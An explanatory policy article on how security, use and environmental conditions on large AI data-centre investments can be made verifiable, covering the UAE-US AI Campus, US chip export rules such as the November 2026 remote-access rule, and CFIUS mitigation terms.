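# Verifiable security, use and environmental conditions on large AI data-centre investments

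## What a condition on an AI computing investment is

A large AI data centre needs land, electricity, money and specialised chips, and one party seldom owns all four. Those who supply them can set requirements for how the site secures its computers, who may use them and for what, and how much power and water it consumes. Such a requirement is a condition when approval, chips, land or money depend on it. A condition is verifiable when someone other than the party it binds can find out whether that party has met it. A campus is a site with one or more AI data centres, and developers now usually plan campuses of hundreds of megawatts or more.

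### One campus and the parties to it

In 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), G42 leads the project. G42 is an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother. The American partners in the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

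Each party contributes something it could withhold. The Emirati government decides on land, permits and, since Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026, air defences. Nvidia makes the chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses advanced chip exports, decides which foreign buyers need its permission. Until July 2026, even Microsoft and OpenAI needed a licence to equip their planned sites in the UAE, and getting one could take months, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. BIS has since exempted a short list of buyers, giving up some of its power to withhold permission.

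Khazna Data Centers, which G42 owns, is constructing the buildings and is the operator, the party that runs the site and has to show that it meets the conditions. Khazna announced that two Abu Dhabi banks have agreed to lend it $2.62 billion for up to ten years. The loan is for the company's general growth, not this campus alone, so the banks probably have less say over how any single site runs. Lenders elsewhere have become choosier about large AI campuses, according to EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026), and choosier lenders can ask more of borrowers. The tenants pay rent and may also hold the records of who used the computers, which a condition binding only Khazna would not cover.

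Electricity comes through the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (Ewec), which could delay or ration a connection. Ewec will buy the output of a new 2.6-gigawatt gas-fired plant, due to start in 2029 (Khaleej Times, *Taweelah C*, 2026). The plant will serve the whole grid, and a campus drawing 5 gigawatts would need the full output of nearly two plants that size. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand.

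In Abu Dhabi, one man holds several of these roles. He advises the government on security and controls the lead investor and, through it, the operator. A statement from the government, the investor or the operator therefore does little to confirm a statement from another of them. At Meta's 1-gigawatt Prometheus site in Ohio, the roles are more separate: Meta backs the project, a company called EdgeConneX will run it, and a group of banks was selling $3 billion of loans for it in the spring, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Selling $3 Billion Debt for Meta’s Prometheus Data Center* (2026).

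Only a small part of the Abu Dhabi campus exists so far. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports, citing a Khazna executive, that by August 2026 the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand capacity to customers before the end of the year. Nvidia's recent systems need very roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, 200 megawatts would supply about 100,000 chips, and the full first gigawatt would supply about 500,000.

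Published accounts disagree about how much capacity $30 billion buys. Reuters applies the figure to the first gigawatt, but the Emirati AI minister, quoted by Cabral (2026) in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, spoke of "more than $30 billion" for all 5 gigawatts. That would be about $6 million per megawatt. The American data-centre company DataBank (2026) borrowed about $11 million per megawatt ($2 billion for 180 megawatts) in Texas for buildings that it leases out, so Reuters' version is more believable, though it may still be too low. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives figures for Elon Musk's company xAI in late 2024 that imply about $60,000 per chip. Half a million chips at that price would use up the entire $30 billion. This estimate is crude, but it explains why control over chips gives so much leverage.

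These parties set conditions on security, use or the environment. A security standard protects the chips and the AI models on them from theft and intrusion. For example, G42 reportedly removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its data centres under American pressure. A standard for evidence of use requires records or measurements that show who used the computers and for what kind of work, such as a log of the hours each customer spent on each chip. An environmental standard might cap power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Bloomberg's *AirTrunk secures $2.97b green loan for Malaysia data centre* reported that AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data-centre company, has a PUE target of 1.37, compared with a global average of about 1.5 to 1.6, for a Malaysian site that it financed with a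 US$2.3 billion "green" loan.

### The five parts of a verifiable condition

In the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the UAE and US governments promised to launch the first gigawatt "while meeting robust US security standards" and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. Nobody could prove a breach of the security promise, because the governments never named the standards.

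A condition that a verifier can test has five parts. The first is a requirement precise enough that the operator could clearly fail it. The second is evidence that would settle whether the operator has met it. The third is a verifier, a party that checks the operator's claims, such as a government, a lender's adviser or an independent auditor. The fourth is the verifier's right of access to the places, people and records that hold the evidence. The fifth is a consequence for failure that both sides know in advance.

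"Robust security" would take dozens of clauses to spell out. One of them might start from a remark by Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security. In Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026) he called for protection that extends to "every vendor with remote access" to a data centre's systems. That is a sensible aim with no test attached. As a clause, with illustrative time limits, it could run:

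> An outside vendor's employees may log in remotely to a server that holds licensed chips only through the operator's gateway, with a hardware security key, in a session that the gateway records. The operator must keep the records for two years. A BIS-appointed assessor may, at 24 hours' notice, enter any building that holds licensed chips, copy the records and try to log in by another route. If the login succeeds, the supplier may not ship more chips until the assessor confirms in writing that the operator has closed the route.

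| Part | The press release | The clause |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Robust" standards, none of them named | No vendor login outside the recorded gateway |
| Evidence | None specified | Session records and an attempted login |
| Verifier | A working group of the two governments | An assessor whom BIS appoints |
| Right of access | None specified | Entry and copying at 24 hours' notice |
| Consequence of failure | None specified | Shipments stop until the operator closes the route |

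Small differences in wording can change what a condition covers. The clause covers "any building that holds licensed chips" rather than "the Abu Dhabi campus" because, after the Iranian attacks, the Emirati authorities will likely spread the later phases over several sites, as Reuters' sources expect. A clause tied to one address would miss the other sites. The UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China is less precise. A Chinese contractor is building Ewec's new gas plant and a Chinese bank is among the lenders, while Ewec names data centres among the reasons for rising demand. This Chinese involvement probably doesn't count as an AI tie, but the phrase "AI ties" is too loose to settle the question.

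Negotiators can easily leave out the right of access, because it looks unnecessary when the operator is cooperative. In late 2024, a CSIS delegation to the UAE toured a G42 and Microsoft data centre. The hosts allowed the visit as a courtesy and could have refused it or cut it short. A verifier who can visit only by invitation can't learn much from not being invited.

### Four kinds of evidence

Documents such as ownership registers, customer contracts, access logs and earlier audit reports are the cheapest evidence. They cover long periods and include facts that no instrument can detect, such as who owns a customer. But the operator usually writes or keeps them, and even a true document can mislead. G42 told the CSIS delegation that it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies in November 2023. According to CSIS, Bloomberg later reported that the holdings had passed to Lunate,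 an Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by the same national security adviser as G42. The sale papers would satisfy a requirement that G42 own no such shares, but not one that covered every company the adviser oversees.

Inspection means that someone visits the site and looks. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed from G42's facilities. This is better evidence than G42's word, but Microsoft had $1.5 billion invested in G42 and so was not a disinterested witness. On the delegation's own tour, G42 and Microsoft representatives described the security controls as typical of American commercial practice, and the visitors found nothing to dispute this. Such a tour provides limited evidence. Visitors can check locks, cameras and equipment labels on the day they come, but they can't see who is logged in from abroad. CSIS points out that customers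 use AI chips remotely, so the wrong people can get computing power without the hardware moving.

Physical measurement uses instruments such as electricity meters, water meters and temperature sensors. If a 100-megawatt building draws only 15 megawatts all month, its computers are running far below full load, whatever the operator reports. The reading is only as reliable as the meter's placement and tamper protection, and it does not show whose work used the power.

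Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement, generated by a chip, about the chip's identity and the software it runs. At the factory, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check the chip later, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its software and uses the secret key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against that of the approved software. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.

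If all three match, the verifier has strong evidence that a genuine, identifiable chip is running approved software at that moment. This holds only while the key stays secret and the list of approved fingerprints is sound. Attestation alone does not show which country the chip is in or what a customer is doing with it, so a condition on use also needs customer records and probably meter readings.

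### Before the release and after it

A condition precedent is a requirement that the operator must meet before the other side releases chips, money, land or approval. A continuing condition binds the operator for as long as the campus runs or the agreement lasts. A supplier can enforce a condition precedent simply by withholding delivery until the operator meets it. Under a continuing condition, the supplier has already handed something over and needs another way to enforce the condition, such as withholding the next shipment, charging a fee or using a right to take something back. Suppliers and lenders may therefore divide a delivery into tranches, instalments of chips or money that they release one at a time, each after a check.

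Which form of condition will work often depends on the available evidence. Nobody can measure a data centre's PUE before it is running. A bank can make an engineer's design calculation a condition precedent to a construction loan, but only a continuing condition, checked with meters, can hold the operator to the result. For 100 megawatts of computing equipment, a rise in PUE from 1.37 to 1.55 increases the total draw from 137 megawatts to 155.

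BIS already allows G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence, on the condition that they become US companies by a deadline in April 2027. If they miss it, they lose that status unless BIS approves them again. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes the deadline from the rule as 10 April, while Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status* gives 6 April. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes a 270-day approval, so the two dates may reflect different starting points. Counting from the rule's publication on 14 July 2026 gives 10 April, and counting from its announcement on 10 July gives 6 April. The difference hardly matters to policy, but it would matter to an exporter with a shipment booked for 8 April. A lapse would stop new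 licence-free deliveries but would not by itself bring back chips that had already arrived.

### Rules, promises and announcements

A binding condition is part of a law, a licence or a contract, and somebody can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that its makers can drop, with some damage to their reputation. A press statement describes a situation, usually from the viewpoint of someone with an interest in how it looks. The Commerce Department has issued both a press statement and a binding rule for the same country. It promised robust security standards in a press release. The final rule, which amends the export regulations, was published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Publication there gives legal notice to the public and the courts.

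Binding and voluntary terms can also appear in the same announcement. DataBank announced that its Texas loan comes under a financing framework that mandates PUE, water and carbon criteria, and in the same sentence mentioned its goal of carbon neutrality by 2030. The goal does not bind the company, though the criteria may. The announcement gives no figures for the criteria, so an outsider cannot check whether DataBank meets them.

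Press statements are poor evidence even of simple facts. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Emirati officials visiting Washington put the campus's first phase at 500 megawatts, whereas Khazna and the UAE's ambassador to the United States have spoken of an initial 200. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the ambassador also announced in May that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived. A verifier would treat that announcement as a reason to request the export records and serial numbers, and then inspect the racks.

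Financing can also be announced before anyone is obliged to provide it. In January 2026 the Saudi AI company Humain and the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund announced non-binding financing terms of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts. In November they signed agreements worth up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The part for chips covers about 25 megawatts. More may follow, but counting the January figure as committed capacity would so far have overstated the capacity with financed chips by a factor of about ten.

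## Export licences as conditions on chip supply

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a foreign buyer, and the government can attach terms to it. American officials have no general right to enter a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi, but they can forbid Nvidia to supply it. An operator that needs further shipments of chips therefore has good reason to accept American terms that apply on its premises.

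### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover a product's export from the United States, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country to a new holder or use. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so BIS also claims control over certain chips made abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip stays under US control even after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server.

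The exporter normally applies for the licence, so terms about the campus reach the operator indirectly. If BIS wants to know who will use the chips, the exporter has to get the answer from the operator, and BIS will not grant the licence without it. After delivery, BIS depends on the operator wanting further shipments or on help from the host government. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but in November 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

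### The Validated End-User programme

Licensing every shipment separately is slow for a campus that takes deliveries for years. In October 2024 BIS introduced the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorisation, under which it would examine a data centre once and suppliers could then ship to it without individual licences. The programme covered countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. BIS estimated in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that it would receive only ten applications.

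An applicant had to list its current and potential customers, disclose its dealings with companies on US sanctions lists, and describe who could enter the building or log in to its systems. It also had to explain how it would keep banned vendors out of its supply chain. Its security plan had to cover the relevant standards of NIST, the US standards institute, along with activity logs, staff vetting and incident handling. The plan also had to state how much computing each intended use required, which a verifier could have compared with later use. The applicant's own government had to assure the US government that the use would be safe and secure. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application, and BIS set out the conditions in a letter.

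After approval, the operator had to report every six months on its inventory of chips, when each delivery had arrived and who had received it, how it was using the computing, and what each customer used. It also had to allow reviews of its records, including on site, and promptly report any material change. The US government could suspend or revoke the authorisation. As written, the rule provided for evidence, a verifier, access and a consequence, which is more than most of the later rules did. It gave only examples of requirements, such as a ban on supplying computing "above prohibited thresholds" to countries of concern, so their precision depended on the individual letters.

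### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later the outgoing Biden administration issued a much larger scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import without limit, unless they belonged to a company from an embargoed country. BIS would refuse licences by default for the embargoed countries and Macau. Every other country received an allowance of 790 million TPP, which its government could raise to up to twice that amount by making security commitments to the United States.

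Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing capacity. To calculate it, one multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the length halves, so the TPP is the same. Advertised speeds are often twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros, but BIS does not count this speedup. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, according to the regulation text republished on CustomsMobile. An allowance of 790 million TPP was therefore about 50,000 H100s, a figure that Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion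 framework* also gives. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, a country's whole allowance would have used the full power capacity of one of the 100-megawatt buildings in Abu Dhabi.

Under the rule, anyone planning a larger campus in one of these countries would have needed one of two kinds of validated status. A "universal" authorisation would have let an American or allied company build in any country not under embargo. A "national" one would have covered named locations up to a set scale. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) attributes the change to the number of parties in a modern data centre, where one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may control the logins.

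Holders of a universal authorisation had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million identical chips could have placed 70,000 in the UAE. Holders also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorisation, according to the text on CustomsMobile. A verifier can check percentage limits like these with an inventory and simple arithmetic, if the inventory is accurate.

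The rule also contained a security baseline for validated companies. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule and 15 January 2026 for the baseline. Neither date had any practical effect, because days before the May deadline the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend dozens of governments by ranking them in a second tier. Nvidia had attacked the rule on similar grounds before its publication. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SIA fire back at US gov's new export restrictions* quotes Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, calling it a "last-minute" policy that would harm the US economy.

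BIS kept the older controls, including the licence requirement for Chinese companies' purchases anywhere in the world (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Its security baseline therefore probably never bound anyone, and it offers no evidence on whether such a baseline would have worked.

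### The January 2026 terms for sales to China

BIS next set detailed conditions for chip sales to China and Macau, where it had previously presumed refusal. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application to sell certain chips there on its merits. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, is just under the TPP limit. To qualify for this review, the exporter must certify a list of terms, some of which are much easier to test than others.

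| Term | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs no better than the application states | Tests on every shipment before export | Independent laboratory in the United States |
| Sales to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of US sales of the same chip | Shipment totals, counted in TPP | Exporter |
| The sales do not delay American customers' orders | Supply and order data | Exporter |
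| No military or blacklisted user gets remote access | A description of customer checks and a list of certain remote users | Buyer, through the exporter |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | A written description | Buyer, through the exporter |

The laboratory test is the best of these terms. The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory and connection speeds. It must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export except its fee, and BIS can withdraw its qualification at any time. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself. That should be enough, since a manufacturer that understated a chip's performance would presumably do so for the whole model, not just a few units.

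The 50% cap is also easy to test, because exporters keep shipment records and BIS can ask for them. The rule's preamble states the cap in units and the regulation states it in TPP, but for a single model the two give the same answer. The period over which US sales are counted matters more. It runs from the day the model first went on sale in the US to the day of the application. If American customers had bought a million H200s by then, China's limit would be 500,000, available at once, and it would grow only if Americans kept buying the model.

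The terms on remote access rest on much weaker evidence. The exporter must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose parent company is based there. It relies on the buyer for these names and for an account of how the buyer checks its customers. The buyer must also not pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to anyone not named in the licence application. An exporter in California would have no obvious way to detect that someone in China had copied the weights. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not require the buyer to admit inspectors. In its summary BIS asks for proof of "sufficient security procedures", but the regulation itself requires the exporter to describe the site's physical security and sets no standard for it.

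The volume approved under these terms is still large. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The report is second-hand, and approved chips may not have been delivered. But if all those chips matched the H200, they would total about 14 billion TPP, or 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country by default.

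### From the March draft to the November rule

A March 2026 draft rule for worldwide chip sales set tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, with terms that included site inspections and investment in the United States. At 2 kilowatts per chip, those thresholds correspond to about 2 and 400 megawatts, so the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have exceeded the higher one. Officials can verify an investment fairly easily, but verifying it doesn't show them who uses the chips. The rule that BIS issued in November contains neither the tiers nor the investment requirement, and deals mainly with a gap that had opened since the draft.

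Rented computing was a gap in the licence rules. An older rule, from October 2023, required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. It did not specify whether a foreign data centre that rented computing to a Chinese company held its chips "for" that company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers who could not buy the chips themselves. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that exporters also asked whether the 2023 rule still applied after the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did in guidance dated 31 May.

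The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529), took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it is binding while the agency is still collecting comments.

### The threshold in chips

Under the new rule a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a restricted company. A restricted company here means one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In H100s the threshold is:

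12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Fewer of the newer chips are needed to exceed the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough, and they would fill between four and five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Even 758 chips at 2 kilowatts each need only about 1.5 megawatts, so an operator could exceed the limit using about 1.5 per cent of a 100-megawatt building's power.

Suppose an operator rents the German subsidiary of a Chinese retailer 500 H100s at a site near Frankfurt and 300 at another in Munich. The subsidiary counts as a restricted company because of its parent. Each site alone is below the threshold, and together they reach about 12.7 million TPP. The total counts only if the sites are "linked data centres", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole".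 A verifier would need network diagrams and scheduling records showing whether one job can run across both sites, because contracts will not settle the question.

If two unrelated restricted companies each rented 500 H100s at one site, it would be less clear whether their chips count towards the same limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests a separate limit for each. WilmerHale describes a count of what restricted companies receive, which seems to mean one limit for all of them. The difference could determine whether a data centre with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

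BIS also says that the 2023 rule has always covered rentals in which a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. The two tests cover different cases. A Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre uses more than half of its computing but stays below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. One that rents 1,000 of the 50,000 H100s on a large campus uses only 2% of its computing but exceeds the new threshold. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That may have been an attempt to comply with the older test.

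### What a supplier has to know

The supplier in the Frankfurt example may not know who rents the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" under the regulations already includes awareness of a high probability. The new rule also requires a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence before it ships.

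BIS cannot compel a German operator to disclose its customer records, but an operator that refuses will struggle to buy chips because its supplier would carry the legal risk. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, says in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* that "knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware". However, the presumption applies only when information is missing, so an operator that provides a complete but false customer list does not trigger it unless something else makes the supplier suspicious.

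The inquiry also extends to whom the customer serves, because the word "for" covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains AI models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. For example, a Dutch software firm might rent 800 H100s in Frankfurt to train a model for a Chinese bank. Its ownership papers would be entirely Dutch, and only its contracts or training records would reveal the bank. For such cases, Katten recommends that operators obtain statements of intended use, ban resale by contract, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers.

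The duty continues after delivery, so end use remains a condition on chips that the operator already owns. If the Frankfurt operator buys its chips for German customers and later rents 800 of them to the retailer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. The operator must obtain that authorisation even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement in writing.

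Operators that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, if the supplier reports the details to BIS. The retailer in Frankfurt might qualify, unless it also used the chips to write product descriptions, because the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Katten warns that under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems have only 90 days before they too need a licence, which contradicts the exemption.

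### Five countries and a monthly report

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it weighs the strength of the country's own export controls and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. (The UAE has its own licence requirement, with exceptions for named companies.)

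Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States may receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Summaries of the rule sometimes wrongly assign this duty to the American recipient. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month and lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, quantity, TPP and date. The exemption does not extend to the worldwide control on rentals, so an American cloud company that imports its chips into Malaysia without a licence still needs one to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese customer.

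BIS can use these reports to add up how many chips an American company has taken into Malaysia and compare the total with what an inspector finds there, but it cannot tell from them how the company uses the chips. Operators under the Data Center VEU programme would have had to report their chips' use every six months, customer by customer. The November rule abolished that programme along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, though a general VEU programme for other goods remains. BIS gave up its only standing arrangement for regular reports on use and on-site reviews at approved AI data centres, but it can still write such terms into individual licences.

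### Too broad or too narrow

The most serious objection to the rule is that Congress may never have authorised part of it. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its powers to such services. The House passed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips, and that a change in their use has long counted as a transfer. That argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips for a known purpose, and looks weaker when an operator in Frankfurt bought its chips lawfully years ago and is only changing customers.

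WilmerHale also finds the threshold low. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the November threshold. But that allowance was for buyers in ordinary countries, whereas the November threshold counts only computing that goes to restricted companies, so a lower number is not surprising. A better objection is that a data centre with no Chinese customers still has to investigate its customers' owners, and perhaps their clients, before it can buy chips.

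Economic costs are likely, though the estimates are modest. The five countries have about 7 to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, according to analysts at the Singaporean bank DBS quoted in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects and says that when a developer cannot tell a lender when the chips will arrive, "the financing waits". In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case Malaysia would lose 0.19 percentage points of growth in 2027, assuming that disruption lasts six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

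Some companies could also face conflicting laws. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that carrying out US restrictions on Huawei chips could violate Chinese sanctions law. Okun and Viterale raise the possibility in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Beijing will take the same position on the new rule. An operator that turned away a Chinese customer to satisfy its American supplier might then break Chinese law.

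Many members of Congress think that American chip controls in general are too weak, and the text of the November rule offers some support for that view. A restricted company can rent 757 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres without triggering the rule. At 40% of peak speed, a common rate in training, 757 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is close to the European Union's AI Act threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk. A company could not easily combine the separate sites for one large training run, because such a run needs fast connections between chips, and connecting the sites would make them linked data centres. It could easily divide smaller experiments and the running of finished models among them. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs much more effectively than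 it restricts a company's total use of American chips.

A bigger weakness is that the rule relies on what customers tell operators and what operators tell suppliers, and gives BIS no new way to inspect a data centre. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, suggests how slow investigations can be. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and American agents and Singaporean police carried out on-site checks, but the US government did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate. Congress is considering stronger tools, including the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where chips are. BIS has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

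The approvals for China also make the rule harder to justify. The administration approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, but it now requires a licence before a German data centre can rent 758 chips to one of them. The two policies are compatible, because the January terms exclude Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies could otherwise rent abroad. But the rental threshold also counts H100s, even though BIS is willing to license the slightly better H200 for sale in China.

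BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing services. Operators with Chinese customers will therefore probably have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

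## Conditions in investment approvals, land leases, subsidies and loans

An export licence can affect a data centre in almost any country, but only through its chips. Governments can also set conditions when they screen foreign investors, lease land or pay subsidies, and banks can do so when they lend. The law limits what each of them may require. For example, a committee that reviews national security has no authority over cooling efficiency, while a bank may set any condition the borrower accepts.

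### Screening foreign buyers

Suppose an Emirati fund wants to buy the company that runs a 300-megawatt campus in Texas. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review the purchase and either clear it with conditions or ask the president to block it. The law allows the committee to negotiate or impose "any agreement or condition" that reduces a national security risk arising from the transaction. It could therefore limit the fund's access to the servers but could not cap the site's water use. An American-owned campus would not need CFIUS clearance, even if its security were worse.

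CFIUS reviews Emirati investment in the United States but has no authority over a campus in Abu Dhabi. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts 18 notices from UAE investors across all sectors, behind only China and Japan. Notices about computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting rose from one in 2023 to six in 2025.

CFIUS negotiates its terms before clearance, when the parties most want its consent. In 2025, parties withdrew 61 notices, mostly after CFIUS had told them of a risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. They refiled 51 of these. In seven other cases, they abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or because they rejected the ones it proposed. CFIUS cleared 15 of the year's notices, about 7%, with contracts containing such terms, which it calls mitigation agreements.

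The annual report lists typical terms, and an agreement for the Texas campus could combine several of them. The company would appoint a government-approved security officer. Only authorised people could enter the data halls or log in, only authorised vendors could supply equipment, and the fund's foreign staff would need approval before each visit. The company could not move stored data elsewhere if the government objected. An outside monitor would check compliance continuously, an independent auditor would test it periodically, and federal agencies would have rights of access and inspection. The company normally pays the monitor and the auditor, so agreements may also require both to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

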